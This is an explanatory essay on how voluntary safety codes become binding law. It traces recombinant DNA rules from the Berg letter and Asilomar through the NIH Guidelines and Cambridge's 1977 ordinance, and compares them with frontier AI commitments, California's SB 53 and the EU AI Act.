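# How scientists' voluntary rules become binding law, from recombinant DNA to frontier AI

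## How a voluntary rule can become binding

Scientists and engineers working with a new and possibly dangerous technology have several times written their own safety rules before any government set rules for them. Molecular biologists did so in the 1970s, when they learned to splice genes, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have done so since 2023. These rules begin as promises. Over the following years, some become duties that a regulator or court can enforce, while others lose their force or disappear.

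Voluntary rules can become binding through a government agency's guidelines or through a statute. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, agreed on precautions for gene-splicing experiments. The next year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, built on that agreement in issuing the NIH Guidelines. The guidelines, revised many times, have governed federally funded laboratories ever since, though Congress has never passed a statute to impose them. AI companies' promises led to a statute in just over two years. Seven companies made safety pledges at the White House in July 2023, and a larger group signed another set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. The office of state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said in *What They Are Saying* that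 it "codifies these voluntary commitments".

The biologists' rules lasted half a century without a federal law to enforce them, while the AI companies' promises were written into law within about two years. Funding explains much of the difference. Many American biologists depend on federal grants, and the agency that awards the grants can attach conditions to them. AI companies raise most of their money elsewhere, so a government that wants them to keep their promises needs some other way to enforce them.

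Some observers expect a voluntary code to prepare the way for law, because it gives legislators wording that has already been tried. Others expect it to forestall law, because legislators will think the problem is already being handled.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA, often from different species, into a molecule that can copy itself inside a living cell. One fear in the 1970s was that a common laboratory bacterium carrying such a molecule might cause an epidemic, though experts on infection thought this improbable.

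*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day. Which models qualify therefore changes as the technology advances. Laws need a fixed threshold, and they often base it on the amount of computation used in training. California's threshold is more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the stricter tier of the European Union's AI Act starts at 10^25.

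### Codes, guidelines, regulations and statutes

A voluntary code is a written set of rules that its authors or signatories promise to follow without legal compulsion. The Asilomar agreement was one. So, at first, was the safety framework, the document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its frontier models. A guideline is advice on how to do something properly from a body with some standing, often a government agency. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency makes under powers that a legislature has given it, and a statute is a law that the legislature itself passes. (The EU uses one of these words differently. Its AI Act is formally a "regulation", but the EU's legislature passed it, so in the terms used here it is a statute.)

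The difference between a guideline and a regulation mattered a good deal in 1976. American agencies usually have to publish a draft regulation and take public comments before it can bind anyone, but NIH's director could issue guidelines for researchers the agency supported without doing either. Fredrickson, the director at the time, admitted in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he couldn't explain the difference when he took the job. He held a public hearing even though he didn't have to, and afterwards NIH changed some of the many "shoulds" in the draft to "shalls".

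Lawyers sort these texts into soft law and hard law. Soft law sets out expectations that government cannot directly enforce, according to the law professor Gary Marchant's definition, quoted in Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*. It includes codes of conduct, professional guidelines and private standards. Hard law, chiefly statutes and regulations, is backed by courts and penalties. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, places presidential executive orders between the two because a president can easily cancel them later.

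A rule is binding if a public body or a court can punish a breach, for instance with a fine, the loss of a grant or an order to stop. A document's title is a poor guide to whether its rules are binding. The University of Oregon warns its researchers that the NIH Guidelines, despite their name, are a term and condition of NIH funding.

### Six routes from promise to duty

In biology, voluntary rules became binding as conditions of funding. A funder requires its grantees to follow the rules and itself punishes a breach by withdrawing the money. NIH (2024) reserves the right to suspend, limit or end its support, or to require its prior approval of an institution's recombinant DNA projects. A university that takes NIH money for any recombinant DNA research must apply the guidelines to all such research on its premises, including projects that others fund. A private company with no NIH money is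 free to ignore them, although an NIH notice records that many private organisations chose to follow them anyway. *Is Japan's AI Governance Really Soft*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes a recent parallel in Japan, where AI guidelines that are not in any statute still work as conditions for public support.

Control of a budget can have a similar effect inside a government. Liu describes the case of the Cybersecurity Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2014. Government auditors began to organise their annual reviews of federal agencies around it in 2016. The following year, a presidential order gave the agencies 90 days to report on how they were implementing it, and an agency that did badly risked a cut to its computing budget. The order never applied to private companies, but many adopted the framework because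 the government was their customer.

Cities and states can regulate laboratories that are beyond the reach of any funder. A city council or state legislature can pass a law requiring everyone in its territory to follow a named outside document, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Local or state authorities then punish breaches with the penalties in that law. The lawmakers get technical rules without having to write them, and privately funded companies come under the same rules as universities. In 1976 this was a real possibility for recombinant DNA. Ann Arbor, San Diego and Cambridge, Massachusetts, all held hearings, and Fredrickson feared a "Balkanization" of the research, with different rules in every town.

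A national statute covers the whole country at once, and the agency or court it names punishes violations. It can also override stricter local rules, which in the United States is called federal pre-emption. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a federal statute could extend the NIH Guidelines to all recombinant DNA research in the country. But a statute needs a majority to pass, and a code that everybody praised while it was voluntary can lose support once it becomes a bill. Liu's example is the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a code that the Obama administration issued in 2012 and said it aimed to turn into law. A 2015 draft bill would have let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforce it. Industry said the draft would block innovation, consumer groups said it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress introduced it. Liu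 attributes the failure to the government's lack of leverage, since it does not fund Google's IT budget and so had no funding to withhold.

SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lists the topics the framework must address but leaves most of the safety rules to the company. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. How much the duty demands therefore depends heavily on what the company chooses to promise. The developer can also change the framework, but section 22757.12 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The duty applies only to this framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote a new framework to comply with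 the law and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary one.

The EU's AI Act sets general duties, and a separate, officially approved Code of Practice describes how a company might meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains, while a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance another way. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company for breaching the Act, but the code has no fines of its own. Similarly, in the American states of Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah, according to Liu, an organisation that follows a recognised security standard such as the NIST framework gains a defence if somebody sues it over a data breach.

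Governments can also enforce voluntary rules with powers that older laws gave them for other purposes. Of these laws, consumer-protection law best fits a broken promise. After the White House pledges of 2023, the law firm Kelley Drye pointed out in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the FTC can act against any company that breaks a public promise to consumers. The agency had already acted against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programmes for moving Europeans' data to the United States, and the states have nearly identical powers. But the pledges relied on words such as "developing" and "prioritizing", which make them hard to break. The FTC must also be willing to act, and Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* describes an agency that appears to have largely stopped bringing cases against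 AI companies.

Private groups can sometimes go to court themselves. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued five AI companies under California's law against unfair business practices, seeking to halt further development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), draws heavily on the companies' own warnings that their technology could cause a catastrophe. A voluntary statement can thus be used as evidence even if it contains no promise.

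Export control, the power to license what leaves the country, does not depend on a company having promised anything. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable them for all customers. Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), thinks the department probably used a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public comment, and calls the episode the first enforcement of export controls on access to an AI model. The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

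An order like that can change what a company risks by refusing a voluntary request, even though it doesn't write any part of a voluntary code into law. Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an order for a voluntary review of new frontier models, which explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, concludes that the review is voluntary "in name only". That conclusion is partly an inference from the timing. OpenAI said publicly that the government had asked for the limited release, but the statements the think tank quotes don't mention the order against Anthropic or any threat of a similar one.

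### The four fates of a clause

Few codes become law whole, so it helps to follow them clause by clause, where a clause is one separable promise or duty. To identify such clauses, *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how AI developers change their safety frameworks, counts a sentence as a commitment if its grammatical subject is the company or one of its officers and its verb expresses a commitment, however weak. "Will" and "must" qualify, as do "intend", "may" and "consider". The study also counts statements of what the company currently does, but not definitions or descriptions of the risks.

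When someone adapts a voluntary text into a later one, one of four things can happen to each clause. Suppose a company has promised, "An outside laboratory will test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge before we release it." This clause and its later versions in the table are invented.

| Fate | What the later text requires |
|---|---|
| Kept | An outside laboratory tests every new model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. |
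| Softened | The company publishes a description of its approach to outside testing. |
| Dropped | Nothing about outside testing. |
| Strengthened | A laboratory that the government has approved does the testing, and the company may not release a model that fails. |

The later text can be a law or a company's revision of its own framework, and either can keep, soften, drop or strengthen a clause. It can also treat two clauses in the same sentence differently. For example, if the company had also promised to publish the test results, a law might require the test but not publication.

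A rule can become binding even as its wording gets weaker. The softened clause in the table commits the company to less than the original promise did, but if it is in a statute with a fine attached, the company can no longer abandon it. The company can delete the original promise whenever it likes, until a public body or court can punish a breach.

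## The research pause, the Asilomar conference and the first NIH rules, 1973–1976

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing the first recombinant DNA experiment to cause alarm. He planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and later to put the combined DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan when one of Berg's students attended a course there, and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991).

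Within two years, joining DNA had become much easier. Researchers in San Francisco had found an enzyme, EcoRI, that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, so that any two pieces cut with it can join. In the summer of 1973 one of these researchers, Herbert Boyer, described at a Gordon Conference, an informal gathering of specialists in New Hampshire, how the enzyme had been used to join two plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) that carried resistance to different antibiotics. "Now we can combine any DNA," somebody exclaimed. Two other participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, those still present voted to send a letter asking the US National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the problem. They also voted to publish the letter, which appeared in *Science* that September.

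The Academy gave the job to Berg, who met six colleagues for a single day in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, reportedly remarked that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. The Berg letter, which eleven scientists eventually signed, did so in July. It urged scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards better or found ways to prevent the molecules from spreading:

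- making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

The signatories asked colleagues to "carefully weigh" experiments with other animal DNA. They also asked the director of NIH to appoint a committee to study the risks and write guidelines. They called for an international meeting early in 1975. NIH set up its committee in October 1974.

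Nobody could punish a scientist who ignored the pause, but by Fredrickson's account the scientists did stop. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent a 16-page reply to the signatories and hundreds of copies to other biologists, pledging to stop plasmid work already under way. Others resented the request. A word was missing from the version in *Nature*, which led the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson to think the request banned research he had been doing for years. He also wished the signatories had presented it "less pompously".

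### Four days at Asilomar

The international meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) reports that 150 people attended, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 members of the press and four lawyers. Berg had chosen the scientists, and the reporters had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened it by warning participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

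Three working groups had drafted proposals. The group on plasmids and phages (viruses that infect bacteria) brought a long and cautious classification of experiments. Joshua Lederberg, who had discovered that bacteria can mate, feared that its recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation". James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the pause to end without restrictions of that kind. The group on animal viruses produced two pages. All its members except Andrew Lewis of NIH thought that most experiments could go ahead under existing precautions for moderately risky tumour viruses. Lewis wanted to wait for safer organisms.

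Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, argued for an approach that made agreement easier. Until then most of the discussion had concerned physical containment, meaning laboratory equipment and procedures that stop organisms from escaping. Brenner led a session on biological containment, which means weakening the organisms so that any that escape will die. Scientists can weaken the host (the cell that receives the foreign DNA), the vector (the plasmid or virus that carries the DNA into the cell), or both. A group of phage specialists worked overnight and had a safer vector designed on paper by morning. The animal-virus group then issued a new report endorsing both kinds of containment, and this time every member signed.

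On the third day, an open letter from the activist group Science for the People circulated at the conference. The bacterial geneticists, molecular biologists and others who wrote it did not believe their profession "capable of wisely regulating this development alone". They wanted the pause to continue until the public had a part in the decisions. Participants did not formally discuss the letter.

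The lawyers made a related point that evening, and the scientists paid more attention. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told them that some regulation was necessary and that government would insist on having a say. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained negligence, strict liability (which can make people pay for harm even when they were not careless) and compensation for injured workers. He suggested in passing that the Secretary of Labor might end up with final authority over their rules. Fredrickson thinks the session made the scientists more determined to finish what they had begun. If so, fear of outside control helped produce the agreement, though the lawyers had not suggested that an agreement would keep government out.

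The organising committee spent that night writing a provisional statement. Participants had copies by half past eight the next morning and had until noon to settle it. Berg would have preferred an informal consensus, but Brenner called for a vote on one sentence, which said that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that the pause was over. An overwhelming majority raised their hands. They argued over the details until the lunch bell, when Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Stanley Cohen, who had worked with Boyer on the plasmids, protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and Lederberg. At least two of them, Cohen and Watson, had signed the Berg letter that called for the pause.

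### The clauses of the Summary Statement

Berg, Baltimore, Brenner, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer sent the final version of the conference statement to the Academy in April 1975, and journals published it in June as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They urged individual scientists to use its proposals "as a guide" until national bodies had established codes of practice.

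The Asilomar statement's central principle is that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organisers admitted that these estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and wanted precautions to be stricter initially than later. They defined four levels of risk, each of which includes the laboratory precautions for the lower levels.

| Risk | Laboratory precautions | Hosts and vectors |
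|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth; entry for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work likely to create a mist | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
| Moderate | Gloves; filters on vacuum lines; air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Only those with an "appreciably impaired" ability to multiply outside |
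| High | Airlocks; showers and changes of clothing; treatment of exhaust air and waste | Only rigorously tested ones whose growth can be confined to the laboratory |

A separate clause required scientists to test a weakened, or "disarmed", host or vector rigorously before relying on it as a barrier. The participants also agreed to make improved versions freely available to every interested investigator, which mattered because few laboratories could develop their own.

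They deferred some experiments because they thought no existing containment was good enough. Scientists were not to clone (copy inside a living cell) DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, such as the smallpox and Lassa viruses, or DNA containing toxin genes. They were also not to grow more than 10 litres of a culture whose products might harm people, animals or plants.

The scientist in charge of a project had to explain its hazards to the staff before work began and train them in containment and emergency procedures. The organisers also recommended periodic health checks, including blood tests that might reveal an infection. They wanted annual workshops to reassess the rules, and gave high priority to research on the risks. Scientists then knew little about how well laboratory bacteria survive outdoors or whether added DNA makes them hardier. Molecular biologists did not usually study such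 things, so the organisers called for joint work with specialists in infection and ecology.

The statement gave no one the job of checking whether laboratories complied. Investigators were responsible for noticing when an experiment needed more containment than the statement suggested.

### From interim rules to the NIH Guidelines

NIH's new committee first met the day after the conference, according to both Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, and Fredrickson. Some accounts give the date as 26 February, which was before the conference ended. The committee proposed that NIH use the Asilomar recommendations until it could write something more specific, and NIH accepted. The overnight draft became the interim rule for federally supported laboratories more than three months before the journals printed the final version.

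The replacement took sixteen months to write. A subcommittee under David Hogness of Stanford, another signatory of the Berg letter, produced the first draft, and the full committee revised it in July 1975 at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Many biologists wrote in to criticise the revised draft, and most of them thought it too lax. A new subcommittee under Elizabeth Kutter wrote another version. In December the committee met at La Jolla, California, with all three drafts laid out line by line, and voted on each item. Its members were scientists, and several worked with recombinant DNA themselves. One member, Waclaw Szybalski, recalled voting against the Asilomar statement. The committee later suggested adding a non-scientist.

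When the committee finished drafting the rules, its chairman telephoned Fredrickson, who had become NIH's director that year. Fredrickson later heard that the chairman returned to his colleagues with drooping shoulders and mumbled, "He wants to have a public hearing on them". The hearing took place in February 1976. Fredrickson then sent the committee a list of questions, which it dealt with in April.

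Fredrickson writes that by then the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists", and that critics in several towns were threatening to seek local rules or bans. He was defending his own decision, and he gives no examples of scientists who broke the agreements. Still, the worry helps explain why NIH issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976 without first completing the study of environmental effects that federal law normally required. NIH argued that hazardous organisms were more likely to escape if it waited.

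### What changed between 1975 and 1976

The NIH committee kept the four levels of physical containment and their names, from minimal to high, and labelled them P1 to P4. P1 corresponds to an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. At P4, scientists work through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

It then set up a separate scale for biological containment in the usual host, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12. EK1 means K-12 with certain existing plasmids or phages. To reach EK2, scientists must weaken the host, the vector or both until the inserted DNA has no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside special laboratory conditions. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, suggests that a laboratory accident might involve a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. At the EK2 limit, about one in 100,000 spills of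 a thousand bacteria would leave a survivor. An EK3 system is an EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments.

The Guidelines assign each kind of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment, such as P3 with EK2. A stronger biological barrier can sometimes make up for a weaker physical one. NIH (1976) said that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research "under less strict conditions", which is true of most clauses but not all.

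| Clause of 1975 | NIH Guidelines, June 1976 | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Containment matched to estimated risk | Set combinations of P and EK levels for each kind of experiment; nobody may lower them without approval from the institution and NIH | Strengthened |
| Weakened hosts and vectors, which the scientists test for themselves | A numerical limit on survival; NIH certifies every EK2 and EK3 system | Strengthened |
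| No DNA from highly pathogenic organisms | The ban also covers moderately risky cancer viruses and cells known to carry any of these agents | Strengthened |
| No cloning of toxin genes | No deliberate cloning of genes for very potent toxins | Softened |
| No large cultures with harmful products | The same 10-litre limit, but the NIH committee can make exceptions | Softened |
| Training and warnings for staff | Adds emergency plans and written reports of accidents and serious illnesses | Strengthened |
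| Periodic health checks | Blood monitoring "where appropriate" | Softened |
| Free sharing of safer hosts and vectors | Investigators must make their strains available to others | Kept |
| Regular reassessment | Review at least once a year | Kept |
| Research on the risks | NIH accepts responsibility for supporting it | Kept |

The rule on antibiotic resistance changed direction twice. The Berg letter deferred experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. At Asilomar the scientists allowed them, even in bacteria that cause human disease, if the laboratory used moderate or high containment. The 1976 Guidelines prohibited them again where the new resistance could undermine a drug used in medicine or farming, except in bacteria already known to acquire that resistance naturally. The prohibition did not apply to *E. coli*, the organism most laboratories were using, because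 it can become resistant to every antibiotic known to act against it.

NIH also added clauses that were not in the Summary Statement. The NIH committee's draft would have let scientists release altered organisms into the environment after enough testing. Curtiss, by now a member of the committee, asked for more precise tests and a review before any release. Fredrickson went further and banned all deliberate release for the time being. The committee also recommended that scientists describe their containment in every paper they published. It hoped this would influence laboratories that NIH did not fund, and Fredrickson agreed that the practice could be "a powerful force for conformity" in science.

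The most important addition was a system of local checks. Every institution with an NIH grant for this research had to appoint a biohazards committee, the forerunner of today's institutional biosafety committees. When the institution applied for money, and every year afterward, the committee would certify to NIH that it had reviewed and approved the facilities, procedures and training. Some commenters on the draft wanted these committees to decide which containment level each project needed. NIH's own committee objected because it preferred national reviewers who would apply the same standard everywhere, and its draft excluded this decision from the local committees' duties. Fredrickson removed that restriction, so each institution could choose whether to give its committee the task.

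Some "shoulds" became "shalls" after the hearing, but the final text uses both. Scientists isolating DNA from an animal virus "shall" use P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, while the minutes of a biohazards committee "should" be open to the public. Yet the Guidelines instruct NIH staff to refuse funding to any project that does not "conform", without distinguishing between the two verbs, so a laboratory could still lose its grant for not following a clause worded as advice.

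### Cloning random primate DNA under both texts

To find a particular monkey gene in a "shotgun" experiment, a biologist breaks up all the monkey's DNA, puts the fragments into bacteria at random and searches the resulting colonies for the one with that gene. Nobody knows beforehand what else the fragments contain. Scientists in the 1970s worried most about viruses hidden in the DNA, since a virus that infects monkeys might also infect people. They also feared that a bacterium might make a hormone or other protein similar enough to a human one to cause harm.

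Under the 1975 statement, the biologist needed a moderate-risk laboratory, with gloves, safety cabinets and low air pressure, and a host and vector that had been shown to grow poorly outside it. Scientists were still developing such organisms, so the experiment had to wait until one was available.

The 1976 Guidelines offered a choice between P3 with EK3 and P4 with EK2. The P3 option looks close to the earlier rule, but it was unavailable because by January 1977, as Singer records, nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval. NIH had certified one weakened strain of *E. coli* for use with either of two plasmids, and one phage, all at the EK2 level. The biologist therefore had to find space in one of the few P4 laboratories in the country. Fredrickson acknowledged the effect in the decision published with the Guidelines, writing that the lack of an EK3 system placed "a moratorium" on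 experiments that required one.

Two provisions of the 1976 rule eased the requirements. Work with embryonic tissue, which is less likely to contain viruses, needed only P3 with EK2. Once the biologist had isolated the right colony and shown that its monkey DNA contained no harmful genes, the requirement fell to P2 with EK1, a low-risk laboratory using ordinary *E. coli* K-12. This second provision was more lenient than the 1975 Asilomar text, which kept such colonies in a moderate-risk laboratory until safer vectors were available. But the 1976 rule required NIH to approve the change, while the Asilomar text had let the biologist alone judge when the DNA was safe.

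### Whom the Guidelines bound

The Guidelines bound NIH's own laboratories and scientists working under its grants and contracts. A scientist applying for a grant had to estimate the project's hazards and state what containment it would use. The university's biohazards committee certified the laboratory. Then a study section, the panel of outside scientists that judges applications for NIH, independently assessed the hazards and safeguards while reviewing the science. Before NIH awarded any money, its staff had to make sure that the project conformed to the Guidelines, had passed this review and came with a signed Memorandum of Understanding and Agreement. NIH awards most grants to institutions, so the university shared formal responsibility with the scientist.

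The penalty for breaking the Guidelines was loss of the NIH grant. There were no fines, and a breach was not a crime. NIH staff were to inspect every P4 laboratory but others only as they thought necessary, so the agency depended on what universities and investigators reported, but few academic biologists could do without its support. Scientists who already had grants had to assure NIH within a set period that they would comply. Those who had made clones under the Asilomar rules had to petition NIH if the new rules required stricter containment.

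The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the original Guidelines were binding only on research that NIH supported. A wider duty on universities that take NIH money came later. By January 1977, other agencies had extended the Guidelines to their own grantees, including the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department, NASA and the Energy Research and Development Administration.

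The 1976 text, as Talbot points out, contained nothing about private companies and foundations. Three weeks before issuing it, Fredrickson had met representatives of industry, and an association of drug manufacturers planned to form a committee to consider whether its members could use the rules. Fredrickson hoped that everyone doing such research would adopt them voluntarily. The Guidelines were still voluntary for a drug company spending its own money, but city councils and members of Congress were soon trying to make them mandatory.

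## City ordinances and failed bills in Congress, 1976–1978

In July 1976, weeks after NIH issued its Guidelines, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits wrote to President Gerald Ford about researchers who did not have to follow them. Talbot records that they urged him to explore "every possible measure" for bringing everyone under the same rules. According to Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, critics at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worried that a professor could escape the Guidelines by taking company money instead of a federal grant.

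Ford responded in September by setting up a committee of federal agencies, which concluded the following year that only a new statute could cover everyone. Meanwhile, Cambridge, Massachusetts, was working out how to impose binding rules on every laboratory in the city.

### The Cambridge moratorium and the citizens' review board

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA work. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting about the construction in a local newspaper's classifieds, but the notice did not mention recombinant DNA and few people came. Several of Harvard's own biologists thought the laboratory unsafe, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch a university committee review the plan. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix* put the dispute on its cover under the headline "Biohazards at Harvard". *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that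 a secretary showed the article to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. Vellucci had quarrelled with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking.

Vellucci held a hearing on 23 June, the day NIH issued the Guidelines. He asked whether the experiments would be safer in a remote P4 laboratory than in a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most crowded cities. Scientists at Asilomar had treated the hazard as something for laboratories to manage, but Vellucci and other councillors treated it as a public health problem for the people living nearby. This gave them a legal basis to act, because Massachusetts towns had long had the power to "remove or prevent" causes of sickness, regardless of who funded them.

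Berg (1976), who had led the call for a pause two years earlier, wrote to the council on 2 July, predicting great benefits from the research. After a second hearing on 7 July, which *A Controversy On Tape* describes, the council voted for a moratorium. Scheffler says the moratorium stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months, while Talbot says it lasted six months and covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The council later extended it, which probably explains the difference in length. The Economist's *One city's concern* put the total delay at seven months.

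The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He considered appointing supporters, opponents and some neutral citizens, but expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists. He told the council in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976) that scientists had started the dispute and that it would be hard to find any who were still undecided. He chose residents instead, including a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor, and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. Sheldon Krimsky, a social scientist at Tufts University with links to Science for the People, also served.

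The board's members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. They saw themselves as a citizens' court and wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. Yet they unanimously recommended allowing it under the NIH Guidelines and a few extra rules. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the argument, both told the Crimson that the board had done well.

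### The ordinance of February 1977

On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to put the board's recommendations into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance No. 874* (1977) allowed recombinant DNA experiments "only in strict conformity" with the NIH Guidelines "or any amendment thereof". This incorporation by reference turned NIH's advice to its grantees into law for everybody in Cambridge, including private companies, and the council would not have to pass a new ordinance each time NIH revised the Guidelines.

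This wording made stricter federal rules take effect automatically in Cambridge, but on its own it would also have let NIH weaken the city's law. The council guarded against that with another clause. If NIH moved an experiment to a lower level of containment than it had set in June 1976, scientists in Cambridge still needed permission from a new city body, the Cambridge Biohazards Committee.

The council also added duties of its own:

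- Each institution had to write a manual of its procedures, submit it to the city committee and train all laboratory staff.
- The biohazards committee that NIH already required at each institution had to include someone from the technical staff and at least one outside member whom the city's Health Policy Board had approved.
- Every P3 experiment needed a host and vector certified to at least EK2.
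- Institutions had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect whether laboratory bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines.
- They had to investigate any unusual illness among the staff and report it to the city's health commissioner.

All these clauses were stricter than NIH's.

The ordinance banned any experiment that required more containment than P3 with EK2. NIH required more than that for random cloning of DNA from adult monkeys, so such work became illegal in Cambridge. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, a small sum for Harvard or MIT. The much more serious threat was that the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

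David Baltimore of MIT, who had helped organise the Asilomar conference, complained to the provost that the city forbade research that was "legal by NIH" standards. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Harvard's biologists had to borrow space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor or further away until their own P3 laboratory was finished. Melvin Chalfen, the new health commissioner, conceded that he knew of no other place in the world with such prohibitions, but he was not very sympathetic. He thought the lack of a safe enough organism for an experiment was a reason to create one.

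In 1978 the council accidentally repealed the ordinance while passing another one. The mistake was discovered in 1980, when Biogen, a biotechnology company, asked about opening a laboratory in the city. Biogen wanted the rules back because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building and preferred strict rules it knew to the risk of a new public fight. In April 1981 the council passed a revised ordinance 8–1, with Vellucci voting against it.

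The City of Cambridge's later *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) gives the city still more independence from NIH. The commissioner can reject any change NIH makes to its guidelines, and if NIH abolishes them, the last version stays in force in Cambridge.

### Other cities and two states

Berkeley and Emeryville, California, also adopted rules in 1977, followed by Princeton, New Jersey, and Amherst, Massachusetts, in 1978 and Waltham, Massachusetts, in 1981. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) gives these dates. New York and Maryland passed statewide laws, and five more states debated similar measures. Ann Arbor, the first city to consider rules, adopted none.

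*Recombinant DNA research* (Krimsky and Ozonoff, 1979) describes these laws as attempts to bring private companies under the rules. But companies could move to avoid a city's rules. Cetus, a Berkeley biotechnology firm that expected the city to regulate it, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville adopted rules too, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce them, according to Scheffler. Harvard, which could not move, became one of the strongest advocates of a single national standard.

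### The bills in Congress

None of the federal bills on recombinant DNA became law, and counts of them vary. Fredrickson counts 12 bills to regulate DNA research in the 1977–78 Congress. Talbot counts 16 on recombinant DNA in 1977 alone. Spivak and colleagues find 14 between the time the Guidelines were issued and the end of 1978, but they count reintroduced bills only once and include some that would only have set up a study commission.

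Senator Dale Bumpers, a Democrat from Arkansas, introduced S. 621, the first of the twelve bills Fredrickson counts, in February 1977, and Representative Richard Ottinger introduced a companion bill in the House. Spivak and colleagues report that S. 621 carried a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. That month NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed legislation, including the penalties. Fredrickson writes that a bad-tempered public forum at the National Academy of Sciences two weeks later ended the scientists' remaining indifference.

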